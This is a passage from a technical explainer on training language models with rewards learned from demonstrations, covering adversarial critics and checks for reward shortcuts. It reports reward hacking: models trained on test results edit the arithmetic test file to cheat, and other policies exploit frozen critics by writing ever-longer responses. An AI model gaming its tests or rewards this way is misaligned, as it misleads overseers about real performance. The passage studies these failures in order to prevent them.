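Inverse reinforcement learning gives a rule for refitting the reward. Under a KL penalty, each reward $r$ has its own best policy, $\pi^*_r$, so we can look for the reward whose best policy is most likely to write what the editor wrote. By the same formula that DPO uses, the log-probability of a demonstration $y_E$ under that policy is

$$\log \pi^*_r(y_E \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_E \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y_E)}{\beta} - \log Z_r(x).$$

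The first term does not depend on the reward. The second grows when the demonstration's reward goes up. The third holds it in check, because $Z_r(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and raising all the rewards together would raise it too. Its gradient with respect to the reward's parameters is

$$\nabla \log Z_r(x) = \sum_y \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)} \cdot \frac{\nabla r(x,y)}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*_r}\big[\nabla r(x,y)\big].$$

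The first fraction in the sum is just the policy's own probability of writing $y$, so the sum is an average over the policy's samples. Putting the terms together and averaging over the demonstrations gives

$$\nabla L = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\nabla r(x,y_E)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*_r}\big[\nabla r(x,y)\big]\Big).$$

Each reward update raises the average reward of the demonstrations and lowers the average reward of what the policy writes now. The second average has to use samples from the policy that is best for the current reward, so samples from an old policy give the wrong gradient. Finding that best policy exactly would take a full run of reinforcement learning after every change to the reward, so trainers instead update the policy a little, use it as an approximation, and then update the reward again.

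The three summaries from before, A, B and C, have reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and $\beta = 0.5$. Suppose the editor would write A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and all rewards start at zero. With a step size of 0.5, each reward changes by the editor's frequency minus the policy's. A's reward therefore rises by 0.4, while B's and C's each fall by 0.2.

| Summary | Editor | Policy at the start | After one update | After two updates |
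|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The editor writes B fairly often, but the policy writes it even more often, so B loses reward at first. The updates shrink as the two columns converge and stop when the policy matches the editor.

If each response has a separate reward, the method ends up copying the editor's habits, as supervised fine-tuning would with unlimited data. Any advantage over supervised fine-tuning must come from something else, possibly from training the policy on its own outputs or from the reward network generalizing from one article to the next.

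### The adversarial game

Many older algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning solved a reinforcement-learning problem each time they adjusted the reward. Ho and Ermon removed that inner loop in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), the origin of the methods described here. They borrowed the idea of a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces imitations and another learns to detect them.

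If $D(x,y)$ is the critic's probability that a response came from the expert, the game for a given prompt is

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_E}\big[\log D(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log\big(1 - D(x,y)\big)\big].$$

The critic wants high values of $D$ on expert responses and low values on the policy's. The policy wants the reverse on its own responses. For a fixed policy, the best possible critic is

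$$D^*(x,y) = \frac{p_E(y \mid x)}{p_E(y \mid x) + \pi(y \mid x)}.$$

At the start of the example, this critic gives A 0.75, B 0.375 and C 0.25, so writing A more often raises the policy's reward most. When the policy matches the editor, the critic gives every summary 0.5. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, describes this equilibrium. The critic's log-odds, $\log D^*/(1-D^*)$, equal $\log p_E/\pi$, which is the score a Bradley-Terry model learns from pairs of demonstrations and samples, except that the samples now come from the current policy.

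The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the original training loop. The policy acts, the critic takes a gradient step on the new behaviour and the expert's, and the policy takes a step to score better under the updated critic. A bonus for randomness keeps the policy from settling on one behaviour too early. Ho and Ermon's critic scored each action in each state, whereas the language-model versions below mostly score a whole response.

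### A critic that compares two answers

A model that solves a hard problem usually writes out its reasoning before the answer, but most collections of expert answers don't include the expert's reasoning. To maximise the probability of the expert's answer directly, trainers would have to add up the probabilities of every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are far too many. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) avoid this sum by learning a reward for the answer alone, so the policy can use any reasoning that leads to a rewarded answer. They presented the method, called Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

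In the simplest version, the critic is a language model that reads a question and one answer, reasons about them, and labels the answer "expert" or "policy". The reward is the probability of the label "expert". Cai and colleagues show that the gradient derived above then reduces to giving the critic a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, and giving the policy a reward of 1 when the critic labels its answer "expert". They train both models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and makes the ones with above-average rewards more probable.

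This version becomes unstable as the policy approaches the expert's level. The critic scores each answer without another to compare it with, so small differences in quality are hard to detect. Once the policy matches the expert, the critic does no better than chance, and the same good answer gets a reward of 1 half the time and 0 the other half. A yes-or-no reward varies most when both outcomes are equally likely, so the policy learns from noise.

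RARO's critic therefore sees the expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, without knowing which is which. It picks the better one or declares a tie. For the two mathematical tasks, the rewards were as follows:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer is better | 1 | 0 |
| The policy's answer is better | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

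A critic that is 70% sure which answer is the expert's should name it, because its expected reward is 0.7, compared with 0.55 for declaring a tie. A critic that cannot tell which answer is the expert's should declare a tie, because guessing has an expected reward of only 0.5. The policy then gets a fixed 0.6 instead of a reward that depends on a random guess. If all the policy's answers to a question tie, none scores above average, so GRPO reinforces none of them. In the experiments, the critic's tie rate settled at about 70%.

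A critic trained only on the latest answers can lose its ability to detect styles that fooled it earlier. The policy may find such a style, abandon it when the critic learns to detect it, and return to it after the critic has trained on other answers. RARO stores all past answers in a *replay buffer* and draws half of the critic's training pairs from the buffer and half from the current policy. Only the critic trains on the buffer, so the policy still learns from fresh answers.

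A single language model serves as both the policy and the critic, with a different prompt for each role. This saves memory and lets the trainers train both roles in the same update. They can strengthen either role by changing its weight in the loss. On harder mathematics, they gave the critic's loss eight times the weight of the policy's.

### What RARO achieved

Cai and colleagues tested the method on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which had no special training in long reasoning. In the Countdown task, the model must combine four given numbers into an expression that equals 24, and OpenAI's GPT-5 supplied the demonstrations. DeepMath contains about 103,000 varied mathematics problems. For the poetry task, the demonstrations were about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 wrote prompts to fit them. GPT-5 also judged whether the model's poem was better than the original.

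| Method | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poetry, 7 billion: wins against the original poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Iterative DPO, best of three rounds | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | not applicable |

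On Countdown, RARO performed almost as well as training with a program that checks every answer. The policy learned to try combinations, note whether each was too high or too low, and start again. In one example, it found $48/(19-(11+6))$ on the twentieth attempt. Raising the reasoning limit from 256 to 4,096 tokens increased its accuracy from 33.1% to 61.3%, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7% throughout.

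The gap between RARO and supervised fine-tuning on DeepMath is harder to interpret. The dataset includes worked solutions, but Cai and colleagues discarded them because their method does not use them. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to state answers without showing its work, and the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the starting model. Another baseline had the starting model write an explanation for each expert answer, then fine-tuned it on the explanations and answers. That reached 48.6%, well below RARO. Fine-tuning on good worked solutions might have done better than either baseline.

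Iterative DPO is close to SPIN. Its accuracy on Countdown fell from 40.4% after the first round to 32.2% after the third, so new losing samples were not enough by themselves to improve accuracy. But these runs started from the fine-tuned model, which probably no longer tended to reason, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the critic.

Mathematics is also unusually easy for a pairwise critic, because the critic's task is close to checking answers. If the policy's final answer matches the expert's, the obvious verdict is a tie, and if they differ, the critic can try to work out which is right. Two good summaries of an article seldom match, so the poetry result should carry more weight for an editor.

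On the poetry task, RARO's win rate rose with model size, from 7.8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 17.2% at 3 billion and 25.0% at 7 billion. Fine-tuning reached 2.3%, 2.3% and 5.9% at the same sizes. This result is more relevant than the mathematical ones because it uses human demonstrations of a task that no program can check. However, even the largest model lost three times out of four, the judge was an AI model, and both the policy's and the critic's rewards fluctuated during training. Cai and colleagues do not know how much of the fluctuation reflected real ambiguity about what makes a good poem.

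To see which parts of RARO mattered, they removed one at a time and retrained the smallest model on DeepMath:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic gives a verdict without reasoning | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The first two changes could therefore be chance, although Cai and colleagues call every drop significant. The last two are more convincing because the training records show what went wrong. A critic that could not reason rated every pair a tie, which gave the policy nothing to learn from. Without the buffer, the critic's reward swung sharply after about 300 steps, and the critic also ended up rating pairs as ties. Both versions finished at about the level of supervised fine-tuning,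 which scored 35.7% at this size.

Each training step took only 15% longer with the critic than with a verifier on Countdown, and 32% longer on DeepMath. RARO also needed more steps, because the critic has to learn to judge before its verdicts are useful.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (October 2026) uses a simpler critic. Its only source of reward is a judge trained alongside the policy, which outputs a single token that stands for "reference" or "generated". The training recipe is meant to keep the judge from becoming too strong too quickly. If the judge identified every generated answer with certainty, all of them would earn the same low reward, and the policy would get no signal about which were better.

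### A critic with eight features

RARO's critic can respond to anything in an answer, which makes it powerful but hard to inspect. Cai and colleagues could not derive a stable set of criteria even from its written explanations. By contrast, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) introduces PARED, a method that reduces each response to eight numbers and gives the critic only those.

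Two of the numbers are ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10, which Google's Gemma 3 27B model supplies. Five say how much of the response belongs to each of five topics, which a standard statistical method finds from the words. The eighth is length. The critic is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products in pairs:

$$D(x,y) = \sigma\big(w^\top P_2(\phi(x,y)) + b\big), \qquad r(x,y) = \log D(x,y).$$

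Here $\phi$ gives the eight features and $P_2$ expands them into 44 terms, each with a human-readable weight in $w$. Because of the logarithm, equal proportional changes in $D$ have equal effects on the reward, so raising $D$ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the reward as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8.

Training starts with a critic fitted to the demonstrations and the initial policy's responses. The policy then writes new responses, the program refits the critic, and GRPO updates the policy with a KL penalty. Each refit gives half the weight to the initial data and half to responses from the last 30 steps, with their matching demonstrations. The features stay the same.

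A critic this simple can reward only limited kinds of resemblance to the demonstrations. Once demonstrations and policy responses have the same average on all 44 terms, the critic can do no better than score everything 0.5. If an editor's summaries stand out because they put the main event first, and no feature measures that, PARED cannot reward that ordering.

The main experiment used questions from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-5.1 wrote one set of demonstrations for adults and another for children, and each audience had its own critic. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the trained policy's responses with the original model's on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged each pair in both orders, and Wiliński and colleagues excluded pairs where the two judgments disagreed.

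| Method | Starting point | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Original model | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| DPO on converted pairs | Original model | 46.9% | not reported |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness ratings as reward | Original model | 72.4% | not reported |
| PARED | Original model | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| DPO on converted pairs | Fine-tuned model | 82.0% | not reported |
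| Helpfulness and harmlessness ratings as reward | Fine-tuned model | 73.8% | not reported |
| PARED | Fine-tuned model | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED worked best as a second stage. It did worse than fine-tuning when it started from the original model, but added almost seven points when applied after fine-tuning. It also beat DPO trained on a fixed set of converted pairs, 85.8% to 82.0%. This is only weak evidence that retraining a critic is better than using fixed pairs, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly and DPO ran for 250 update steps against PARED's 1,250, with different settings.

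The ratings come from a much larger model and carry information that the demonstrations do not. Training from the original model on the average of the two ratings, with no critic and no demonstration text, reached 72.4%, and the difference from PARED could be due to chance. Much of PARED's 64.6% with 500 demonstrations may therefore come from the rater, but there is no ratings-only run at that size to compare it with. The evidence for the critic is stronger after fine-tuning, where the same ratings alone lowered the win rate from 79.0% to 73.8% and PARED raised it.

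Results were weaker with Gemma 3 4B. Fine-tuning it on the same 4,000 demonstrations left it level with the original, at 50.1%. PARED scored 51.7% starting from the original model and 61.8% starting from the fine-tuned one. The gain came mostly from responses for children. Training the fine-tuned model directly on the ratings reached 75.9%, so the critic did worse here than the ratings it was built from. PARED did better with Qwen on the UltraFeedback prompts, using demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2. Its win rate was 71.7% starting from the original model and 66.6% after fine-tuning, compared with 56.1% for fine-tuning alone.

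Wiliński and colleagues also tested whether refitting the critic matters. With a critic frozen at the start, the fine-tuned Qwen model won only 58.1%, because it learned to earn reward by writing longer responses. When they removed length from the features, the frozen critic did almost as well as the refitted one, at 83.7% against 84.6%. In this experiment, refitting helped mainly when the critic had a weakness the policy could exploit.

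None of these demonstrations came from people, despite the paper's title. AI models wrote them, another model rated the responses, and yet another judged the results. The experiments show that PARED can move a small model towards a stronger model's behaviour, as judged by an AI, but they don't show that it can learn an editor's standards.

### Adding a critic to a verifier

Where a program can check answers, a critic can take on the qualities the program misses. A bug fix may pass every test and still be useless to a colleague because it rewrites the whole file. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the two signals:

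$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[y \text{ passes}] \times D(x,y).$$

A passing fix gets a reward equal to the critic's probability that a human wrote it, so a probability of 30% gives a reward of 0.3. A failing fix gets 0, however human it looks. The reward has to use the probability itself rather than PARED's $\log D$, which is always negative and would score a passing fix below a failing one.

In bug fixing, the method raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as human ones. Training on the tests alone gave similar accuracy, but the model rewrote programs from scratch despite being instructed not to. In story writing, where an AI judge replaced the verifier, the win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's verdict alone led to a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human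 ones.

A third task let the model cheat by editing the file that tested its arithmetic. Models trained on the test result alone cheated almost every time, even with a KL penalty. With the critic, cheating fell to 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, even though a tenth of the demonstrations, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, contained cheating. Because the reward multiplies the test result by the critic's score, a blatant cheat that the critic scores near 0 gets almost nothing. Adding the two signals would still give it nearly 1 for passing.

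Damani and colleagues also tried the critic without the verifier. The model learned to make small edits but became no better at fixing bugs, and it barely improved at the arithmetic. This seems to conflict with RARO, in which a model learned mathematics from a critic alone. The results probably differ because Damani and colleagues' critic was a plain classifier that judged a single answer without reasoning, much like the weakened critics in RARO's ablations. Such a critic easily learns to recognize style, which is visible on the surface, but hardly learns to recognize correctness.

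The critic can also pick up the wrong part of the style. Given full stories, it relied on length, and the policy's stories grew and shrank as the policy adapted to it. Training became steadier when the critic instead read another model's short descriptions of plot, tone and style. Damani and colleagues say that careful engineering reduced the instability but did not remove it.

### Matching features without a critic

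The instability comes from training two models against each other, and one way to avoid it is to fix the standard of comparison. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, keep a frozen copy of the initial model and use its internal activations as a long list of features $\phi$. The policy writes $n$ continuations of a text, and sample $j$ earns

$$r_j = 2\,\phi(y_j)^\top \phi(y_E) - \frac{2}{n-1} \sum_{k \neq j} \phi(y_j)^\top \phi(y_k).$$

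The first term rewards similarity to the demonstration, and the second subtracts similarity to the policy's other samples. Suppose two summaries both have a similarity of 0.9 to the editor's. If their average similarities to the policy's other samples are 0.5 and 0.9, the first gets a reward of 0.8 and the second gets 0. The second term keeps the policy from writing the same safe summary every time. Because the program recomputes this term from new samples at every step, it also keeps the reward up to date with the policy, even though the features never change.

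With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this approach solved 54.8% of problems on standard coding benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for supervised fine-tuning and 53.5% for reinforcement learning on test results. It also beat fine-tuning on raw code without tests. It predicted unseen demonstrations at least as well as fine-tuning did, which is surprising because fine-tuning trains prediction directly. The largest model had only 7 billion parameters, and the samples in training were only eight tokens long, so it is unclear how the method would handle long responses. Because its features are fixed, the method also cannot learn to detect a fault they do not already represent, whereas a retrained critic might.

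### The probability of the reference answer

An even simpler way to get a reward from a demonstration is to have the policy write some reasoning $z$, then measure the probability it assigns to the expert's answer $y_E$ after that reasoning. The reward is either this probability, $\pi(y_E \mid x, z)$, or its logarithm. This method doesn't require training a critic or having the policy write an answer.

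In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared several versions on 3-billion-parameter models. All of them worked on mathematics problems with short answers. On the MATH benchmark, a Llama model solved 44.2% of the problems when it learned from the plain probability, 43.3% when it learned from its logarithm, and 42.7% when it learned from ordinary rewards for correct answers.

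The plain probability of a long answer is too small to be a useful reward. If a policy gives each token of a 200-token proof a probability of 0.5, the whole proof has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. Raising every token to 0.55 makes the proof almost 200 million times more probable, but the reward is still effectively zero. The logarithm rises by 19, which is a usable signal. In the experiments, models rewarded with the plain probability mostly learned nothing on long answers, while those rewarded with the logarithm only matched supervised fine-tuning.

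The method matched fine-tuning because it had more or less become fine-tuning. On proofs, the Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to nine, so the model went straight to the answer. Early in training, shorter reasoning correlated with a higher probability of the expert's answer, so training favoured it. Penalties for short reasoning kept it long but made the results worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that an earlier team beat fine-tuning on long answers with a related reward, after training for about ten times as long.

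Cai and colleagues used rewards of this kind as a baseline for RARO. At 7 billion parameters, the better of two versions reached 49.3% on DeepMath, the best result without a verifier except for RARO's. In poetry it won 3.9% of comparisons, compared with 25.0% for RARO. The weak poetry result makes sense because the task has many good answers. With an editor's summary, for example, the probability reward favours whatever reasoning makes the editor's exact words more likely, without scoring the summary the policy would have written. A critic scores the policy's summary, so it can reward a good one that is worded differently.

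## Checking that the signal rewards quality and not origin

A critic can reward a good summary in unfamiliar words only if it has learned what makes a summary good, and it may not need to learn that to fit its training data. When every preferred summary comes from the editor and every rejected one from the model, any sign of who wrote a summary is enough for the critic to get the labels right. If the editor writes 60 words and the model 90, the critic can simply count words. The policy then learns to write shorter summaries with the same mistakes.

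More data does not solve this, because even a perfect critic scores a summary by the log-ratio of its probabilities under the editor and the model. Suppose the editor opens 80% of summaries with the date and the model opens 20% that way. Suppose also that the editor gets the facts right in 98% of summaries and the model in 80%, and that the two features are independent.

| Summary | Score for the opening | Score for the facts | Total |
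|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with the date, facts wrong | $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ | $\log(0.02/0.2) = -2.30$ | −0.92 |
| Opens another way, facts right | $\log(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$ | $\log(0.98/0.8) = 0.20$ | −1.18 |

The inaccurate summary scores higher. The critic has made no error, since that summary is more typical of the editor relative to the model.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

The usual first check is to keep some articles out of training and count how often the critic scores the demonstration above the model's summary on those articles. A related measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen demonstration scores higher than a randomly chosen model response, with ties counting as half. If three demonstrations score 2.0, 1.1 and 0.4, and three model responses score 1.5, 0.3 and −0.2, the demonstration scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs,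 so the AUC is 0.78.

An AUC near 1 means the critic separates the two sources almost perfectly. At 0.5, its scores carry no information about the source, either because the two kinds of text are alike or because the critic cannot detect the difference. Below 0.5, the model's responses tend to outscore the demonstrations. The model may have surpassed its demonstrators, or it may have learned to produce something the critic overrates.

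These values don't show what the critic is responding to. Wiliński and colleagues fitted PARED's eight-feature critics to tell GPT-5.1's demonstrations from responses by GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model. On held-out prompts, the AUC was 0.833 for the adult audience, 0.910 for children, and 0.875 for the two combined. When GPT-5.1 also wrote the comparison responses, using neutral instructions instead of the demonstration instructions, the combined AUC fell to 0.676. Much of the original separation may therefore have come from differences between the two models. Some of those differences could be in quality, so the control gives reason to suspect, but doesn't prove, that the critics relied on a shortcut.

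Near-perfect separation can also be useless for training. In *TAD* (2026), a study of robot policies, a critic reached an accuracy of about 0.998 within a few steps, but the policy trained on it did not improve. The researchers suspect that the robot's actions revealed their source. Training the critic less lowered its confidence but did not raise the policy's success rate either.

### Ranking outputs from the same model

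During training, the policy writes all the summaries, and the critic has to distinguish the better ones from the worse ones. A more relevant test is therefore to sample several responses to each prompt from one model and have a judge compare the highest-scoring response with another from the same set. If the score were unrelated to quality, the highest-scoring response would win about half the time.

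Wiliński and colleagues ran this test with 16 responses per prompt from GPT-OSS-20B. The critic's choice beat a random alternative in 58.2% of comparisons that were not ties. The figure was 62.7% for children and 54.1% for adults, with a 95% confidence interval for adults that includes 50%. The advantage was barely detectable even though the critic's AUC was 0.833.

The researchers plausibly suggest that the 16 responses were often so similar that there was little to choose between them. But the critic may instead mostly recognise GPT-5.1, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations. Letting the judge pick the best of the 16 would help, because the win rate of its picks would show how much room for improvement there was.

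Repeating the test with more samples is also useful. If the score tracks quality, choosing from 50 responses should give a better result than choosing from two. If quality falls as the number of samples rises, the score is selecting for something harmful.

### Correlation with length

Length needs a separate check because it is easy to measure and often differs between sources. When Wiliński and colleagues fitted a critic using only length and topics, its scores on held-out responses correlated with length at 0.94 for adults and 0.92 for children. A high correlation is a warning, though some of it may be legitimate. If the editor's summaries are better partly because they leave less out, a good reward will tend to favour longer ones.

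A stronger test removes the difference in length and measures the AUC again. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) reports such a test on robot demonstrations. Successful demonstrations ended after about 325 steps on average, while defective ones ran to the limit of 500. A measure of the robot's path length identified the defective ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. The researchers then cut every demonstration to 324 steps. In 91% of the defective ones, the robot had already let go of its bowl by then, so the evidence of failure remained. The AUC fell to 0.500, so the measure had detected only the length of the recordings.

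Cutting summaries short would damage them, so a developer working with text would do better to compare demonstrations and model responses of similar length. The developer can also test for the effect of formatting. If removing bullet points from both sets lowers the AUC sharply, the critic was relying on them.

### Agreement with human comparisons

Automatic tests can only check for shortcuts that somebody has thought of. A small set of human comparisons can expose others, if both summaries in each pair come from the current policy. It helps to include pairs in which the longer summary is worse, because a reward that favors length will get those wrong.

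The set can be small, but 100 pairs may be too few. If the reward agrees with the editor on 60 of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, which barely rules out guessing. With 400 pairs, the same rate gives an interval of about 55% to 65%. Perfect agreement is an unrealistic target, since InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

People can also judge the finished policy. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, using a critic that learned alongside them. Annotators compared the trained models with the starting models and with models fine-tuned on the same responses. In almost all these tests, they preferred the model trained with the critic more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time. These judgments are good evidence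 about the policies, but as a check on the reward they come late, because developers get them only after paying for the whole training run.

### Tracking the critic during training

A reward that passes every test at the start can still fail once a policy trains on it. In Wiliński and colleagues' PARED experiments, for example, a frozen critic led the fine-tuned Qwen model to write longer and longer responses.

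The initial critic gave positive weight to length and to its square. Length was measured as tokens divided by 2,048, and the weights for adults were 2.57 and 2.75. For adults, going from 574 tokens to 1,480 therefore adds about 2.4 to the critic's log-odds through these two terms, multiplying the odds of "demonstration" by more than ten. For children, the same change multiplies the odds by almost eight. Length also interacts with the other features, so these figures are not its full effect, but they show how much a policy could gain by writing more.

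| Critic | Mean length, first and last 50 steps | Final AUC | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 574 → 1,480 tokens | 0.076 | 58.1% |
| Refitted | 553 → 648 tokens | 0.54 | 85.8% |

An AUC of 0.076 means a random policy response outscored a random demonstration about 92% of the time, but the policy had not become better than GPT-5.1. Its responses were slightly longer than the demonstrations, which averaged 532 tokens, at the start and nearly three times as long at the end. In a direct comparison, the AI judge chose the policy with the refitted critic 84.2% of the time.

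Removing length from the features almost closed the gap in win rates, which is strong evidence that length caused the failure. But the frozen critic did not cause the same growth in length when training started from the original model, without fine-tuning. In that setting, the direct comparison between the two policies was inconclusive.

Ye and colleagues saw the same failure in a different system. They trained a critic on the outputs of a fine-tuned model, then froze the critic and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the model was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like GPT-5-Chat's. When the critic kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

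Refitting works here because the critic stops rewarding extra length once the policy's responses are longer than the demonstrations. But the refitted critic still detects whether a response came from the editor or the policy, rather than how good it is. If the editor's summaries are wordy, it will push the policy to be just as wordy.

Developers can catch a failure like this early by measuring the critic's accuracy on the policy's latest outputs. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) reports this measurement for models trained to imitate GPT-5 Chat. When the critic learned only from fresh responses, its accuracy fell below chance six times. When older comparisons made up half of each batch, its accuracy fell below chance once, and the final models won 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points more of their comparisons. Older data makes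 the reward less sensitive to sudden changes in the policy. In the example of the editor's dates, the ideal critic scores a summary that opens with the date 2.77 points above one that does not. If earlier versions of the model opened with the date half the time, mixing in equal numbers of their summaries would reduce the gap to 2.01.

Accuracy close to 50% can be mistaken for success. In the run with the refitted critic, the AUC stayed near its starting value of 0.52, while the directly measured distance between the policy's features and the demonstrations' features roughly tripled. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat accuracy near 50% as meaningful only if the policy also improves at the task on held-out questions. In some of their runs, the learned reward rose but the share of correct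 answers did not.

### Comparing two versions of one model

Besides checking for shortcuts, a developer can build the pairs so that fewer exist. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, leave the demonstrations out of the comparison. They fine-tune a model on the demonstrations, sample responses from both the fine-tuned and the initial model, and train a reward model to prefer the fine-tuned model's responses. Both responses in a pair then come from closely related models, so the reward model can't identify the preferred one by a phrase that only the demonstrator uses.

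The experiment used harmless dialogue as the task, GPT-2 as the model, and about 25,600 demonstrations by GPT-4. Each reward model picked the best of $N$ samples from the fine-tuned model. A separate public reward model then judged whether that sample was better than the response the fine-tuned model gives without random sampling.

| Preferred and rejected responses | $N=2$ | $N=10$ | $N=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
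| Demonstrations over the initial model's | 40.1% | 31.1% | 19.3% |
| Demonstrations over the fine-tuned model's | 39.9% | 28.4% | 16.7% |
| Fine-tuned model's over the initial model's | 59.4% | 75.2% | 80.5% |
| Human comparisons | 56.5% | 71.0% | 73.5% |

The first two rows show the harmful pattern described earlier, in which choosing from more samples leads to a worse result. A 40% win rate at $N=2$ would be weak evidence on its own, because a random sample may well be worse than the model's standard response. But the win rate then falls steadily as $N$ grows, which is hard to explain unless the reward favours the wrong things. With the same demonstrations and a different choice of pairs, the win rate rose to 80.5%, higher than with a reward model trained on human preferences.

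GPT-4's ratings were more mixed. On harmlessness, it rated the new reward's choices better than those of the human-preference reward in 42% of cases and worse in 23%, with the rest tied. On helpfulness, tested with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it rated the human-preference reward's choices better in 38% of cases and worse in 32%. GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so it may have favoured responses that resembled its own.

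The repair assumes that everything fine-tuning changed was an improvement. The ideal reward for these pairs is the log-probability of a response under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under the initial one. Sun and van der Schaar also used this difference directly, without training a reward model, and reached 83.5% at $N=50$. If fine-tuning taught the model to open with the date, both the trained reward model and the direct difference will reward opening with the date. The repair removes only the clues that the model failed to learn from the editor.

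It also takes more computing resources than pairing demonstrations with existing outputs. The developer needs a fine-tuned model and samples from two models before reward training can begin, and the direct calculation requires keeping two or three language models in memory. Picking the best of 1,000 samples took 46 to 50 hours on the researchers' two graphics processors. The researchers never refitted the reward during policy training, so a policy could still over-optimise it.

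### Right and wrong answers from both sources

Fanconi and colleagues instead include both expert and model writing among the positive examples and among the negative ones. Their method is for problems with a final answer, and their demonstrations include the expert's reasoning.

| Author | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | The original reasoning | The same reasoning with errors added |
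| Model | Reasoning that reaches the expert's answer | Reasoning that reaches another answer |

The label can no longer be inferred from the author alone. For school mathematics, a program made the errors by flipping arithmetic signs, changing numbers slightly, or swapping the final answer with an earlier result. For medical and general science questions, ChatGPT wrote plausible reasoning that led to each wrong option.

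An experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics shows what each part adds. The AUC here measures how well the reward separates correct solutions from incorrect ones.

| Training data for the critic | Policy's accuracy | AUC, correct against incorrect | Correlation of reward with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without matching answers | 31% | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| With matching answers | 56% | 0.77 | 0.47 |
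| With matching answers and all three kinds of error | 56% | 0.85 | 0.54 |

Sorting the model's own attempts by their answers accounted for most of the improvement. The added errors made the reward better at ranking solutions but did not improve the trained policy. With both changes, the reward's correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

In the main experiments, with three models and three datasets, the method beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine cases. That count uses the best of three versions in each case, which favors the method. The reward could also rank outputs from the same model, since choosing the solution it scored highest out of 16 beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from a policy that had trained badly and still solved only 55.7% of problems after selection. The best version of the same model solved 85.8% without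 selection and 88.8% with it.

The method's main drawback is that it needs answers a program can compare. With such answers, a developer could skip the critic and reward the policy for matching the right answer. When Fanconi and colleagues did this, accuracy was higher than with the learned reward in all nine cases. The learned reward is still useful for ranking solutions when nobody knows the answer, and for finding the step where the reasoning goes wrong. Training the learned reward took three critic updates for every policy update, and versions that scored every token were often unstable.

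Only part of this repair works for the editor's summaries, because a summary has no final answer to match. A program could change a date in the editor's summary, or turn "rejected" into "approved", and label the original as preferred. Both versions would have the editor's style and almost the same length, so the critic would have to check the facts against the article. A person, or a judge the developer has reason to trust, would still have to sort the model's own summaries into good and bad.

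## Whether converted demonstrations beat supervised fine-tuning

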